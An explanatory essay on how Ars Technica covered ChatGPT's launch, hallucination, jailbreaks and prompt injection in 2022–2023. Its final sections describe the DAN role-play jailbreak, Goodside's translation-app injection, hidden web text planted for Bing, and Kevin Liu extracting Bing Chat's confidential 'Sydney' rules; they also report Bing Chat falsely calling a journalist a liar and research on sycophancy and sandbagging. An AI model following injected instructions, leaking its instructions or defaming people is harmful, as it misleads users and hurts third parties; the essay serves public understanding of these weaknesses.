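# How Ars Technica covered ChatGPT's launch and the first jailbreaks, 2022 to 2023

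## ChatGPT's release and what Ars Technica reported in its first year

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. The American company OpenAI released it to the public on 30 November 2022. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published its first report the next day and kept covering the chatbot through the following year. Its AI reporter, Benj Edwards, wrote most of the coverage.

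Ken Fisher had the idea for Ars Technica as a graduate student working in Harvard's IT department. He started the site in 1998, and the magazine publisher Condé Nast bought it ten years later. Fisher told the Columbia Journalism Review in about 2011 that Ars drew scientists, IT specialists and technologists, while its sister title Wired wrote for a mainstream audience. Ars Technica's *U.S. Media Kit* (2025), a brochure for advertisers, puts its American readership in 2024 at 5.4 million people a month and stresses how many of them make technology decisions for a business. Both descriptions come from people with an interest in promoting the site, but they agree, and they suggest that its readers would be willing to read technical explanations.

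Edwards stayed at Ars until it dismissed him in early 2026, as Maggie Harrison Dupré first reported in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. According to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), he was working with a fever when he pasted a blog post into ChatGPT, and he then printed ChatGPT's paraphrases as the blogger's own words. Fisher said a review of recent work had found no other case. Neither account ties the episode to the articles of 2022 and 2023.

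### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes by predicting what comes next, based on the large amount of text it was trained on. Edwards gave a good example, which Simon Willison, an independent researcher who blogs about such models, quoted in April 2023. If the older model GPT-3 is given the words "Mary had a", it will usually add "little lamb", because that phrase appears so often in its training text. If "In the hospital" comes first, the likely next word becomes "baby". A chatbot builds its answer by repeating this step many times, and no step includes a check on whether the sentence is true.

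A model that only continues text is poor at conversation, so OpenAI trained it further. According to OpenAI's release post (2022), people first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to score answers, and adjusted the chatbot to favour answers that scored well. In one example from the post, a user asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. An earlier model, InstructGPT, replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT first pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then played along.

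The first limitation OpenAI listed was that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and it gave three reasons why this was hard to fix. The ranking stage had no source of truth to score against. Training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. The sample conversations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, but the people writing the samples go by what they know themselves. For example, if a trainer confidently writes down a date that the model lacks, the model may learn only to sound confident. OpenAI also warned that rewording or repeating a question could produce a different answer, and that the model tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked for clarification.

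OpenAI had two safeguards against harmful requests. It had trained the model to refuse some of them, though the company said the model would still sometimes comply. A separate content filter warned about or blocked certain kinds of text. OpenAI expected the filter to miss some unsafe material and block some harmless material, and it asked users to report both kinds of mistake.

Few people at OpenAI seem to have expected much from ChatGPT. According to a passage that Willison quoted on his blog, employees bet on how many people would try it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million users within five days.

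### The first report and the wider press

The account below is based on other people's descriptions of the Ars Technica articles and the passages they quoted, not on the articles themselves. Much is therefore unknown, such as whom else an article quoted or how much space it gave to doubts. The most serious gap is the launch report of 1 December 2022, because no independent account of its text has been found. It is unknown whether Ars passed on OpenAI's warnings about wrong answers or mentioned the filter at all.

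Ars covered ChatGPT well before most online and television coverage began. For CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University's journalism school, counted stories in databases of online and television news. Some news sites covered the chatbot early, but online coverage rose substantially only in January and February 2023, about two months after the release. By then, there was also business news to cover. BuzzFeed said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, Microsoft built a related chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival, Bard. Television stations began airing chatbot stories almost daily at around the same time, led by the business channel CNBC. Later coverage was not necessarily less careful. Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do*, published on 24 January 2023, told readers that the chatbot has no standard for judging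 accuracy and quoted OpenAI's own list of faults.

For the rest of the year the main source is Willison, who posted short dated notes on Ars articles, often with a quotation. Ars quoted him in July, August and November 2023, and also in September, in a piece about a rival chatbot that he also posted a note on. He helped review Edwards's April explainer on why chatbots make things up, and in November 2024 he joined Edwards for a live Ars event about Bing Chat. Given these ties, his approval should count for little. He also mostly noted articles that he appeared in, so the three below may well be more sceptical, or simply more technical, than the rest of Ars's coverage.

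### July 2023: was GPT-4 getting worse?

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and by the summer many heavy users were convinced that it had got worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then appeared to prove them right. The study tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on the same questions. Its most widely shared result concerned prime numbers. GPT-4 was shown 500 primes and asked whether each was prime, and it was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

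Edwards's report ran under the headline "Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced". Willison, who noted the report on 20 July, was among the unconvinced. He thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off and people were noticing flaws that had always been there. Ars instead quoted him on OpenAI's silence about its updates, which he said might be the biggest story. He asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways" every few months.

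The headline's doubt held up well. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a program that always answered yes would have scored 100% and one that always answered no would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite numbers (numbers that are not prime), the pattern reversed, with the March version nearly always guessing "prime" and the June version nearly always guessing "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the default guess had changed. They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come from the long and costly first stage of training, from its behaviour, which cheaper later training keeps changing. They also objected to how the study scored the programming test. The June version had started adding explanatory text around its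 code, and the study counted such answers as failures without checking whether the code was correct.

Chen and his colleagues later widened the prime test to 1,000 numbers, half of them composite. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 called 99.7% of the numbers composite, which would score about 50% on an evenly split list. But the March version's 84% is well above chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that neither version could do the task.

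The choice of composites probably explains most of the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of those end in an even digit or a 5. They report that the March version handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5 correctly, but they also show it getting 4,323 wrong, which is divisible by 3. So the March model could apparently do some easy arithmetic, but far less than the 97.6% figure had implied.

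The change was still real. By June, GPT-4 had largely stopped working through such problems step by step, even when told to, and its average answer on the prime test had shrunk from 638 characters to about four. In a second test, which asked how many numbers in a short range had a certain property of their digits, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves said that people whose carefully tuned prompts have stopped working get little comfort from hearing that the model still has the capability. OpenAI conceded on 20 July that some tasks might get worse even as most of its measures improved.

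Given that evidence, the Ars headline looks about right. Scientific American found other news reports stating without qualification that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but James Zou, a co-author of the study, told the magazine that it was very hard to say whether the models were getting better or worse in general. Four weeks after the Ars report, Hagy's Fortune article, *The Iowa school superintendent who used ChatGPT to ban books explains why* (2023), still reported the fall from 98% to 2% without mentioning the objection. Willison's complaint about unannounced changes also still looks justified. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT-5 that was run twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second run, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

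### August 2023: the Iowa school library

The Fortune article was about a school district in Mason City, Iowa. A state law signed in May 2023 required school libraries to remove books with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act", and gave them about three months to do it. Popular Science's *School district uses ChatGPT to help remove library books* (2023) was the first to report how the district did this. Administrators listed commonly challenged books and took off those that people had challenged for reasons other than sexual content. They then asked ChatGPT whether each remaining book in their libraries contained "a description or depiction of a sex act". They put the nineteen books for which it answered yes into storage, including *The Color Purple*, *Beloved* and *The Handmaid's Tale*.

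Bridgette Exman, the assistant superintendent responsible, made only modest claims for the method. She said nobody could read every book in the time available, and the district wanted a process it could defend. She had checked some answers against books she had read and taught as an English teacher, and the district's teacher librarian found nothing surprising on the final list. Edwards's headline, "An Iowa school district is using ChatGPT to decide which books to ban", makes the chatbot's role sound larger than it was in Exman's account.

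Willison, whom Ars quoted again, objected to the question itself. He wrote on 16 August that frequent users would immediately recognize such a prompt as unlikely to produce reliable results. OpenAI does not disclose what text its models learned from, and a model that had never seen the full text of a novel would have little basis for a useful answer about its contents. It would still answer, because, as the "Mary had a" example shows, a model can always produce some continuation, whether or not the book was in its training text.

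Other journalists tested the chatbot directly. When Popular Science asked about the 19 books, ChatGPT classed only four as explicit, but the magazine had worded its question differently ("explicit or sexual scenes"), which weakens the comparison. The magazine's repeat questions about *The Kite Runner* are better evidence of inconsistency, because ChatGPT answered once that the novel had little or no explicit content and another time that it describes a sexual assault. Hagy adds that the news site Insider asked the district's question three times and got contradictory answers. OpenAI had warned of this problem in its release post nine months earlier. Willison's point gave readers a reason to distrust even consistent answers, and was probably more useful than these tests to anyone tempted to try the same thing.

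### November 2023: the anniversary

On 30 November 2023 Ars published Edwards's "ChatGPT is one year old. Here's how it changed the world". The only account found of the article is Willison's note, which contains a sentence of introduction and one quotation. The article again quoted Willison, who was hopeful but more cautious than the headline's claim that ChatGPT had changed the world. He asked readers to imagine everyone being able to automate tedious information tasks without a computer science degree, and said he was "seeing glimpses" that language models might help make that possible.

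The same man had complained in Ars in July about unexplained changes to the model, and in August about questions it had no basis for answering. He quoted nothing else from the anniversary article, so it is unknown whether Edwards mentioned any of the doubts from that summer alongside that hope.

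## What to call a chatbot's false answers: confabulation, hallucination or lying

Edwards's explainer "Why ChatGPT and Bing Chat are so good at making things up" appeared in early April 2023, before that summer's arguments over GPT-4. Willison, who helped review it, called it a deep dive into the "hallucination/confabulation problem" and said that Edwards had talked to various experts about possible solutions. "Hallucination" was already the common name for a false statement that a model presents as fact, but Edwards preferred "confabulation". No independent account gives his argument for the word or the solutions his experts proposed, so the case for "confabulation" below is based on its meaning in psychiatry.

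The problem was in the news that week because of Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), members of the public had told Hood that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in a foreign bribery scandal of the early 2000s involving a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. ChatGPT had also falsely claimed that he went to prison. Prakash explained in *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (2023) that Hood was in fact the whistleblower. He had sent OpenAI a legal notice in March, and AFP reported that he was horrified and stunned by how wrong the answer was.

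### Why a language model makes things up

Edwards's "Mary had a" example helps explain such errors. "Little lamb" is both the most common continuation and the correct one. But when the sentence begins "In the hospital", Edwards gave "baby" and "series of tests" as likely continuations, and nothing in the training text settles which is true of this Mary. Both are good English, so the program picks one. Its choice then becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so if it picks "baby", it may go on to add a name and a birth weight.

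The model estimates the probability of each possible next word given all the words so far, P(next word | words so far). The probability of a whole answer is the product of those estimates. Truth affects the estimates only indirectly. People have written many true sentences about familiar subjects, so a model that imitates them will often be right. On an obscure subject, the model has little to imitate except the general pattern of such sentences. News reports about bribery mostly connect people's names with charges and prison sentences, and much less often with having reported the crime. That may be why the model falsely said Hood had gone to prison. This is only a guess about one answer, but one would expect such mistakes from a system that works this way.

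A model could still answer "I don't know". Models seldom do, partly because of how developers have tested them, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is then worth a tenth of a point on average, so a model scores highest by answering every question. The firm's own index takes a point away for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, a guess is now worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only when p is above one half.

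### The case for each word

The best argument for "hallucination" is that people already use it. Researchers in machine translation used it for their systems' failures in the 2000s. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta launched Galactica, a model for scientific text, with a warning that language models are prone to "hallucinate". Meta withdrew the model two days after launching it, partly because of its inaccuracy. The Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense of the word in 2023. But the word is a poor description, because hallucinating means perceiving something that is not there, and a chatbot that invents a prison sentence has not perceived anything.

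"Confabulation" at least refers to the right faculty. In psychiatry, a person confabulates when they fill a gap in memory with a falsehood they believe. The word captures how a model produces something plausible where it lacks a fact, without suggesting that it intends to deceive. But belief is part of the definition, and it is doubtful that a language model believes anything. Most newcomers will also have to look the word up.

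That second weakness was Willison's main concern. *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* (Willison, 2023) calls Edwards's article excellent but argues for much blunter language. Willison was answering people who had objected to his tweet that "we accidentally invented computers that can lie to us". They told him that lying requires intent. He agreed that the models have none and called them "fancy matrix arithmetic".

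Willison thought the public needed to learn both that ChatGPT cannot be trusted for facts and that it is not a mind, but he put the first lesson ahead of the second because he saw people being misled as the most direct harm. He thought science fiction had primed them for it by presenting computers as all-knowing and incapable of lying. His warning, "ChatGPT will lie to you", corrects that belief in five words. He contrasted it with a parody of the careful alternative, in which he rejected "lie" for "hallucinate", then "hallucinate" for "confabulate", and finally conceded that even "confabulate" was too human. He used such models every day and wanted others to learn to use them well, so he was not trying to scare people off.

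Edwards had himself used the word "liar" as a warning. In February 2023, the month in which Microsoft's Bing Chat made false claims about him, he wrote that it was deeply unethical to give "a superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company. In the next sentence he called it manipulative to give people the impression that Bing Chat had feelings. So he was already worried about both of the misunderstandings Willison described.

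The word "lie" suggests the wrong precautions. People who suspect a lie look for a motive or question the speaker until the story becomes inconsistent, but neither helps much with a chatbot. In one test, ChatGPT invented a book by the religion scholar Harold Coward and kept answering that the book was real when the user challenged it. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a liar may take this persistence as a sign of sincerity, when they should look the book up elsewhere.

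In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, rejected both "lying" and "hallucinating" and chose "bullshit", in the sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word. A liar misrepresents the facts, or what he believes about them. A bullshitter may do neither, according to the passage from Frankfurt reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, but he misrepresents his purpose by appearing to tell people how things are when he is doing something else. The philosophers argue that the word fits ChatGPT because people designed it to produce text that looks as if it aims at truth, and the program has no concern for whether the text is true. They also think the choice of word matters because metaphors shape how policymakers and the public understand a new technology.

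The term "bullshit" has the advantage of covering correct answers too. If a model is indifferent to truth, it gets things right by luck in much the same way that it gets them wrong, so users should be wary of both kinds of answer. But people usually want to talk about the errors, and the term is an awkward name for those alone. Frankfurt's bullshitter also tries to deceive his audience about his purpose, so the word implies that the model has some intent, unless one attributes that intent to the designers.

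Other critics reject any word that implies a mind. The computer scientist Mary Shaw called the fashion for "hallucinations" appalling, partly because it treats software as human and makes errors sound like charming quirks. Murray Shanahan, who studies AI and cognition, argues that such language encourages users and researchers to mistake statistical pattern completion for thinking. In January 2026, the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie criticized human terms for AI in general, and they later suggested "undesirable output". Edwards came close to this view in August 2025, when he described language models as "voice without person".

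"Undesirable output" is hard to fault for accuracy, but it would also cover an insult or broken code. Someone who has just read a fluent, well-organized answer couldn't tell from the term that the answer might be false. Shaw's complaint about quirks is the stronger objection to "hallucination", but it doesn't apply to "lie" because nobody thinks of a lie as a charming quirk.

Willison and Shaw hardly disagree about the machine, since both deny that it means anything by its answers. They disagree about whether a newcomer is worse off believing a false answer or believing that there is a mind behind it. Evidence about users could in principle settle that, but neither offered much. Willison was probably right in 2023 to put the danger of false answers first, given that Hood's accusers had apparently believed ChatGPT. But he may not have needed the word "lie". The headline on Edwards's explainer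 used the phrase "making things up", which a newcomer can immediately understand as a warning without knowing any psychiatry, and which implies little about motive. Willison used nearly the same words in his essay to explain what "confabulate" meant.

### Which word fits the mechanism

Research that Anthropic published in 2025 gives a way to test these words against what happens inside a model. The company's researchers found what appear to be circuits, or groups of internal components that work together, that make its chatbot Claude decline to answer by default. When Claude has enough information on a subject, other activity suppresses these circuits and it answers. Sometimes the suppression happens when it should not, for example when Claude recognizes a person's name but has little information about that person. Claude then produces a plausible but untrue answer.

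The "Mary had a" account is therefore incomplete, at least for Claude. Predicting the next word explains why an invented answer is fluent, but not why the model sometimes gives one and sometimes declines to answer. The model does have a check, but it seems to test whether the subject is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the particular fact.

"Confabulation" fits best, because the model has a gap in its knowledge, the signal that should have marked the gap fails, and something plausible fills it. "Bullshit" fits somewhat less well, because a system with a working "I don't know" response is not wholly indifferent to what it knows. Hicks and colleagues could fairly reply that a circuit can respond to familiar names without any concern for truth, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without caring about being warm. "Lying" fits worst, because a liar knows the truth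 and says something else, while in this kind of error the model lacks the fact.

Willison had a different kind of false answer in mind. A review by the AI researcher Sam Bowman prompted his tweet. It described two habits that other researchers had found in language models. One was sycophancy, where a model's answers on matters of opinion flatter the user's stated views. The other was sandbagging, which here means that a model is more likely to endorse a common misconception when the user seems less educated. "Confabulation" is plainly wrong for these cases, because a model that gives one person the right answer and another the popular mistake does not have a gap in its memory. "Hallucination" is no better, and "lying" is still a stretch without intent.

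It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the ChatGPT of 2023. Anthropic studied its own model two years later, and a tendency to decline by default presumably comes from the later stages of training, which differ between companies.

### Mark Walters and the value of a warning

Willison's case for blunt language assumes that a warned user will do less harm. A lawsuit in the US state of Georgia bears on that assumption. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real legal complaint filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, he got an invented summary (Tedone, 2026). It accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation, according to the ABA Journal. The real complaint was against Washington State's attorney general and had nothing to do with embezzlement. Walters sued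 OpenAI that June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial, for three independent reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through "actual malice", which in American law means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the risk that it is. He also could not recover damages, a point that OpenAI's lawyers, Gibson Dunn, stress in their account of the case.

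The warnings were a major reason OpenAI won. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) reports that Cason found ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the summary, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Willison had hoped a warning would have roughly this effect.

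It also protected the company. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Goldman (2025) reads the opinion as implying that a developer which takes steps against hallucination cannot have acted with actual malice. He adds that the court refused to hold a developer automatically liable for everything its model makes up. Goldman thought the suit was bogus from the start, so a stronger one, such as one where the user believed the answer and repeated it, might go differently. The intent at issue was always OpenAI's, so the court did not have to decide whether ChatGPT can mean to deceive.

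A warning does less for the person the false answer is about. Hood was not the user, so his reputation depended on users doubting ChatGPT's answers. Some will not, and even Edwards, who had explained the problem to others, printed ChatGPT's paraphrases as quotations in 2026. Hood told The Courier that he had dropped the case, that cost was "a huge factor", and that he could not afford the tens of thousands of dollars it would take. Willison wrote in December 2024 that Hood had settled with OpenAI out of court, but Hood's own explanation is better evidence. By then, Edwards reported, the ChatGPT app stopped with an error message instead of printing Hood's name.

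### How often models make things up now

"Hallucination" is now the most common term in everyday use, and it is also the name of a measurement. Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate", which takes the questions a model didn't get right and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. This is easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are false. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

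In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The firm's other published scores make it possible to work out roughly what three of these models did with every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
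| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers of the three models, but also more than three times as many wrong ones as Carbon. It might be a reasonable choice for someone who can easily check its answers. People in the position of the Iowa school administrators, who had a long list of books and no time to read them, would be better off with a model that declines to answer.

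OpenAI's newest models guess more often than GPT-6 Astra did. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting. Over a longer period, rates have fallen. When the test was new in November 2025, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers in every 100 questions, according to the accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) recorded a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which also got more questions right. The firm revised its questions in October, so rates from before and after are not strictly comparable, but GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, from 51% to 50%.

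These figures probably overstate how often people meet false answers in ordinary use. The questions are difficult, and Artificial Analysis gives the models no tools, so they must answer from memory, whereas many chatbots can now search the web. OpenAI's own number for GPT-6 Astra is far lower. Fortune (2026) found that the company's launch page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the page would show its best estimates. The 2% and the 50% are both called hallucination rates for the same model, but they are too far apart to measure the same thing.

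## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and OpenAI's filters

Within days of ChatGPT's release, people were getting it to write things that OpenAI had trained it to refuse. They called this jailbreaking, after the term for removing Apple's restrictions from an iPhone. On 4 December, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, invited readers to try talking the chatbot into suggesting crimes, a game he found hilarious. His intuition was that OpenAI could never stop this, because the model only predicts the next word and nobody can teach it an absolute rule. He wrote that if a safe chatbot was impossible, the public needed to understand that.

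### DAN

The best-known jailbreak, DAN, appeared the same month. Short for "Do Anything Now", DAN was a character that users asked ChatGPT to play and that supposedly had no rules to follow. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traced it to a 22-year-old college student of electrical engineering who posted on Reddit as "walkerspider". He told Getahun (2023), in *Breaking ChatGPT*, that other Reddit users were making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot and that he had wanted a neutral one. He also thought OpenAI's restrictions blocked material they should have allowed.

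His version took about an hour and a half of testing. DAN made the silly, harmless claim that it had access to human thoughts, but it also described Hitler as "a product of his time and the society in which he lived".

Fixes and new versions then followed each other quickly. According to Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies*, DAN 5.0 appeared on Reddit on 4 February 2023, and DAN 6.0 and a simpler variant called SAM followed on 7 February. OpenAI seemed to add more filters soon afterwards. When Vice tried the role, ChatGPT accepted it but refused to say the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret. The second refusal is weak evidence of new filters, since ChatGPT presumably knew no government secrets.

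OpenAI declined to comment to Vice, so outsiders mostly had to infer its fixes from the jailbreaks that stopped working. A single failed jailbreak was weak evidence, because the same request could get a different answer on another try. The pattern over several months is clearer. In April, Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* that one jailbreak which had worked on ChatGPT's original model succeeded only occasionally with GPT-4. OpenAI told her that the newer model had stronger restrictions.

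By then, Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, was running a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. His newsletter had several thousand followers. Metz found that university professors and tech workers were taking part in jailbreaking, as well as anonymous Reddit users.

### What the jailbreakers wanted

Many jailbreakers did it largely for fun. Albert compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a video game. The maker of DAN 5.0 told Getahun that it was a fun task and also a way to test how popular the post would be compared with other people's versions. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society placed jailbreakers in a tradition dating to the 1950s, when hobbyists learned to manipulate the telephone system. She thought that most of what she saw was playful, but that people could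 use the same methods in less playful ways.

The maker of DAN 6.0 had more serious reasons. He told Vice he disliked the "sociopolitical biases" built into ChatGPT and wanted to make them easier to see. He also wanted to show that there is usually an easy way around rules that restrict freedom. Right-wing influencers were making a similar complaint, calling the chatbot "woke".

Vice answered that the rules existed to counter bias, because a model trained on internet text picks up the racism and sexism in it. For example, when someone asked ChatGPT whether a person should be tortured, it said yes if the person came from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Vice's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a model without rules would be neutral. It doesn't show that OpenAI's rules were fair, since a correction can introduce its own bias.

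DAN was a poor way to settle the question. A model's answer depends on all the text before it, so asking it to play a rule-breaker makes outrageous answers more likely. DAN's answers therefore reveal little about any opinions the rules were supposedly hiding. A better test would have been to compare how often the ordinary chatbot refused similar requests about different groups or politicians.

The maker of DAN 6.0 also said that he was helping programmers by exposing the chatbot's failures, and OpenAI partly agreed. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "democratized red teaming", in which the public looks for weak spots, was one reason the company released its models. He said the company was considering paying people who reported faults. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that users' attempts were helping OpenAI build its guardrails. However, other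 people could also use a jailbreak posted on Reddit until OpenAI fixed it. The company said it would warn, suspend or even ban users who kept breaking its policies.

The argument for the filters is that people might misuse the chatbots in the meantime. Jailbroken chatbots had endorsed violence, invented a conspiracy to spread a virus and explained how to make weapons. Even the DAN makers who spoke to Getahun generally agreed that some filters should exist. One of them, David Blunk, said that OpenAI was right to take responsibility for its model but that the restrictions had become too tight.

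Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face was more concerned with the method. He told Vice that safety measures added after training are "inherently limited", because the model has already learned from the abusive text. Developers could instead choose the training text more carefully, but that takes much more work and money.

It is unclear what Ars Technica told its readers about any of this. A search for independent accounts of an Ars report on DAN found none, but it was cut short, so such a report may well exist. The articles by Vice, Getahun and Metz don't mention Ars, and none of the 17 posts that Willison filed under Edwards's name is about DAN.

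### Prompt injection

Ars's reporting on prompt injection, a related weakness, is better documented and began before ChatGPT existed. In September 2022 a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot, built on GPT-3, that replied to anyone who mentioned remote work. Pranksters soon got it to threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. They also got it to print its instructions, which were to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work. Ars covered the episode under the headline "Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered 'prompt injection' hack", and Willison (2022) noted on 16 September that the article quoted him.

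Most people had first seen the term "prompt injection" only days earlier. Willison (2022) proposed it on 12 September in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after the researcher Riley Goodside published some examples. Willison is often credited with the term, but Willison (2025) credits a Twitter user who had used it on 13 May 2022.

Goodside's examples involved translation. Suppose a translation app built on GPT-3 puts the developer's instruction to translate before the user's text, then sends both to the model as one continuous text. If the user's text is itself an instruction, the model may follow it instead of translating it. Goodside showed that this could happen even when the developer's instruction warned the model about such tricks.

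Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases in which someone types a command into a box meant for, say, a user name. Programmers can reliably prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar defence for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how they are built. Using a second model to check for attacks is not reliable either, because it also has to read the suspicious text, which can contain instructions for the checker.

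In December 2022, Willison had already called jailbreaking "subtly different" from prompt injection. People kept confusing the two, and in March 2024 he published a post saying they are not the same (Willison, 2024). He defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into a model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces these definitions.

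The difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection matters most when the untrusted text comes from a third person. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had added a false detail about himself to his web page in text that human visitors could not see. A day or two later, Bing's chatbot repeated it as fact. Someone who asked Bing about Riedl would have received his planted answer without breaking any rule, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get around the rules.

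### Bing Chat and Benj Edwards

Microsoft announced Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, and Edwards reported it the same day. By 9 February a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, had used prompt injection to make the chatbot print Microsoft's hidden instructions. Willison (2023) quoted some of them that day. The chatbot was to introduce itself as Bing and never disclose its code name, Sydney. It was to write no jokes or poems for influential politicians. If anyone asked for its rules, it was to decline because they were "confidential and permanent".

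Edwards's report followed on 10 February, headlined "AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack". At least one other technology site, Neowin (2023), credited Ars in its own report.

The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* raised a good reason to doubt the find, which was that a model that makes things up could also have made up its instructions. Liu said that the chatbot kept reciting similar text, which is some evidence that it hadn't invented them. On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the rules were real and called them "part of an evolving list of controls", BGR reported.

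On 13 February, a user described how Bing Chat had reacted to the Ars report, and Ars confirmed the behaviour the next day in "AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article". According to Tech Newsday's *Bing Chat AI gives irrelevant replies to ArsTechnica Article* (2023), the chatbot called the report inaccurate, said that Ars had a history of spreading misinformation, and dismissed other publications' accounts as a hoax. Tech Newsday is not a very careful source, since it also says that the chatbot "admitted" to spying on Microsoft's employees, treating its output as a confession, but its summary agrees with what happened next.

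When Gareth Corfield, a reporter at the Telegraph, asked Bing Chat about the article, the chatbot attacked its author, Edwards. On 15 February Corfield posted that he was starting to worry about Edwards's "virtual safety", according to the timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024). The news site Futurism published the details two days later. Harrison Dupré's article, *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, quotes the chatbot's claim that the screenshots and transcripts were "fake and doctored". The chatbot said Ars had not published fake news and blamed only Edwards, calling him "a liar and a fraud".

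Harrison Dupré found that Edwards's article was neither false nor malicious and that the charge of doctoring was baseless. She doesn't describe any examination of the screenshots, but Microsoft had already confirmed that the leaked rules were genuine, so her conclusion is secure on the most important point. She also noted that the case was unusual because experts had mostly warned that people would ask chatbots to write misinformation, whereas Corfield had asked a fairly simple question and had not needed a jailbreak.

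"Confabulation" fits this episode rather well. A chatbot like this has no memory of other people's conversations, so it had no way to check what Liu had seen. Its instructions said that the rules were confidential and permanent, and a denial may have been the most likely continuation. The accusation against Edwards would then be a plausible reason for the denial, produced in the same way. This is a guess, but it explains the replies without assuming that the program was angry with him.

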